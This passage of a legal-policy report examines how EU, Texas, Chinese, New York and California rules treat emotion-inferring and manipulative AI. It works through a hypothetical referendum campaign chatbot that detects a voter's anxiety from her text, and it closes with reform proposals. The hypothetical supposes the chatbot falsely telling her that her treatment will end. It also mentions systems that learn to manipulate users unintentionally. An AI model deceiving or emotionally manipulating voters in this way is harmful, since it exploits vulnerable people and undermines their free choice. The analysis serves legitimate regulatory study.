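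Companies that breach the bans face penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission interprets the bans narrowly, partly because these penalties are so severe. It also allows "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as long as its methods are transparent and its information is accurate.

Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm, but it protects people as buyers, not as voters. Valcke and colleagues doubt that it can settle where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The Digital Services Act deals more directly with effects on a whole population by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation and advertising systems pose to society, including elections. This duty would apply to a feed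 that promoted angry posts, but not to a campaign's own chatbot.

Texas also has a law against manipulative AI, in force since January 2026. It covers systems that someone develops or uses intending to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It would not cover a system that manipulates people into voting against a tax, or one that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

China has proposed requiring some emotion sensing. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft forbade providers from manipulating users' emotions or designing services to make users dependent. But it also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. The draft was open to revision, so the binding requirements may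 differ. A New York law has a narrower requirement that operators of companion chatbots make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

### A campaign chatbot that infers anxiety from text

Suppose Maria's town is in the EU and will hold a referendum on the clinic tax. She texts the campaign's chatbot that she has slept badly since hearing that the clinic might close and her treatment might stop. The software infers from her words that she is anxious and switches from a neutral tone to an urgent one.

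Maria's message is personal data about her health, so the campaign would probably need her explicit consent to use it this way. The label "anxious" is also personal data. She can ask for a copy of it, but she would first have to suspect that it exists.

The chatbot must be designed to make clear that it is an AI system. The campaign does not have to give her the special notice about emotion recognition, because the chatbot infers her mood only from her words and so is not an emotion recognition system under the Act. There may also be no stored label of her mood to disclose. The campaign would have to give the notice if the chatbot also analysed her typing rhythm or the tone of a voice message she sent.

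The political advertising regulation may apply if Maria's conversation counts as an advertisement. If it applies, the campaign could not use what she said about her health to profile her. It is less clear whether changing the tone of a reply counts as targeting, because the regulation mainly covers who receives an advertisement, and Maria started the conversation herself.

The chatbot almost certainly belongs in the high-risk category for election software, because the campaign wants to influence her vote and she reads the chatbot's output directly. This classification has no practical effect in December 2026, because the duties begin a year later. They may not apply at all if the supplier puts the chatbot on the market before then and never significantly changes it.

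Whether the change of tone is illegal manipulation depends on what the chatbot says and what happens next. If it gives Maria accurate figures with more urgency, the campaign can plausibly call that lawful persuasion. If it falsely tells her that her treatment is about to end, it is deceiving her. Even then, a signature or a vote is unlikely to count as significant harm. A message reasonably likely to make patients stop taking their medicine would be different. The campaign's safest course would be to use her anxiety only to decide which accurate information to send her, and to tell her so.

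An American campaign would face fewer limits. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to influence a vote by misleading people about whether they are talking to a machine, but a chatbot that identifies itself can change its tone freely under that law. Text is neither biometric nor neural data. California's main privacy law applies to for-profit businesses, which normally excludes campaign committees, and courts give political speech strong constitutional protection.

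### Proposals for reform

Legislators justified the EU's workplace ban partly by the poor reliability of emotion software. That reason would weaken if the software improved, though the imbalance of power between employers and workers would remain. The duties on high-risk systems also push suppliers to make their software more accurate. Prégent would have the law protect the social uses of emotional expressions, such as comforting a child or apologising, instead of requiring software to read them correctly. Such a rule would protect a councillor even if software correctly detected their frustration.

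Such a rule would be difficult to enforce, however. An inspector can easily check whether a company analyses faces, but would also have to judge whether the analysis undermines an apology or a teacher's encouragement, which is open to dispute. A strict version could also restrict the glasses that help autistic children interpret their relatives' expressions, since the relatives might sometimes prefer to hide their feelings. One workable compromise would be to stop institutions from treating a detected emotion as evidence of sincerity, competence or character, while still allowing assistive uses.

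Others want wider bans. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended prohibiting AI that infers emotions, apart from specific uses such as health and research. ARTICLE 19 called for a ban on developing, selling and using the technology. A broad ban would be easier to understand than the present rules and would cover cameras in stations. But it would need an exception for aids for blind people, such as Seeing AI. If it also covered text, it would need another exception for chatbots that respond to suicidal users, whom New York requires operators to detect.

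A ban limited to political campaigns would sacrifice much less, since campaigns can ask people what worries them. It should cover text as well as biometric signals, with an exception for referring someone in distress for help. It would still not cover a system that used only clicks to learn that a warning works on Maria at midnight.

Legislators could cover that system by dropping the significant-harm requirement for manipulation in elections. This would put political speech at risk, because officials would have to decide which emotional messages were manipulative, and a governing party might use that power against its opponents. An independent regulator and a narrow definition of manipulation, perhaps limited to deception and hidden personal targeting, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

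Requiring stronger consent seems a milder approach, and it suits devices that people choose for themselves. A family can agree to use the autism glasses and stop when it likes. The EU could strengthen consent by adding emotion data to the GDPR's special categories, which would close the gap that Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe. But almost every message reveals some emotion, so a broad definition of emotion data could require explicit consent for ordinary email filters and customer service. People who face constant consent requests tend to agree without reading them.

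Consent also works badly when one person's device records others, or when refusing means going without something necessary, such as the train to work.
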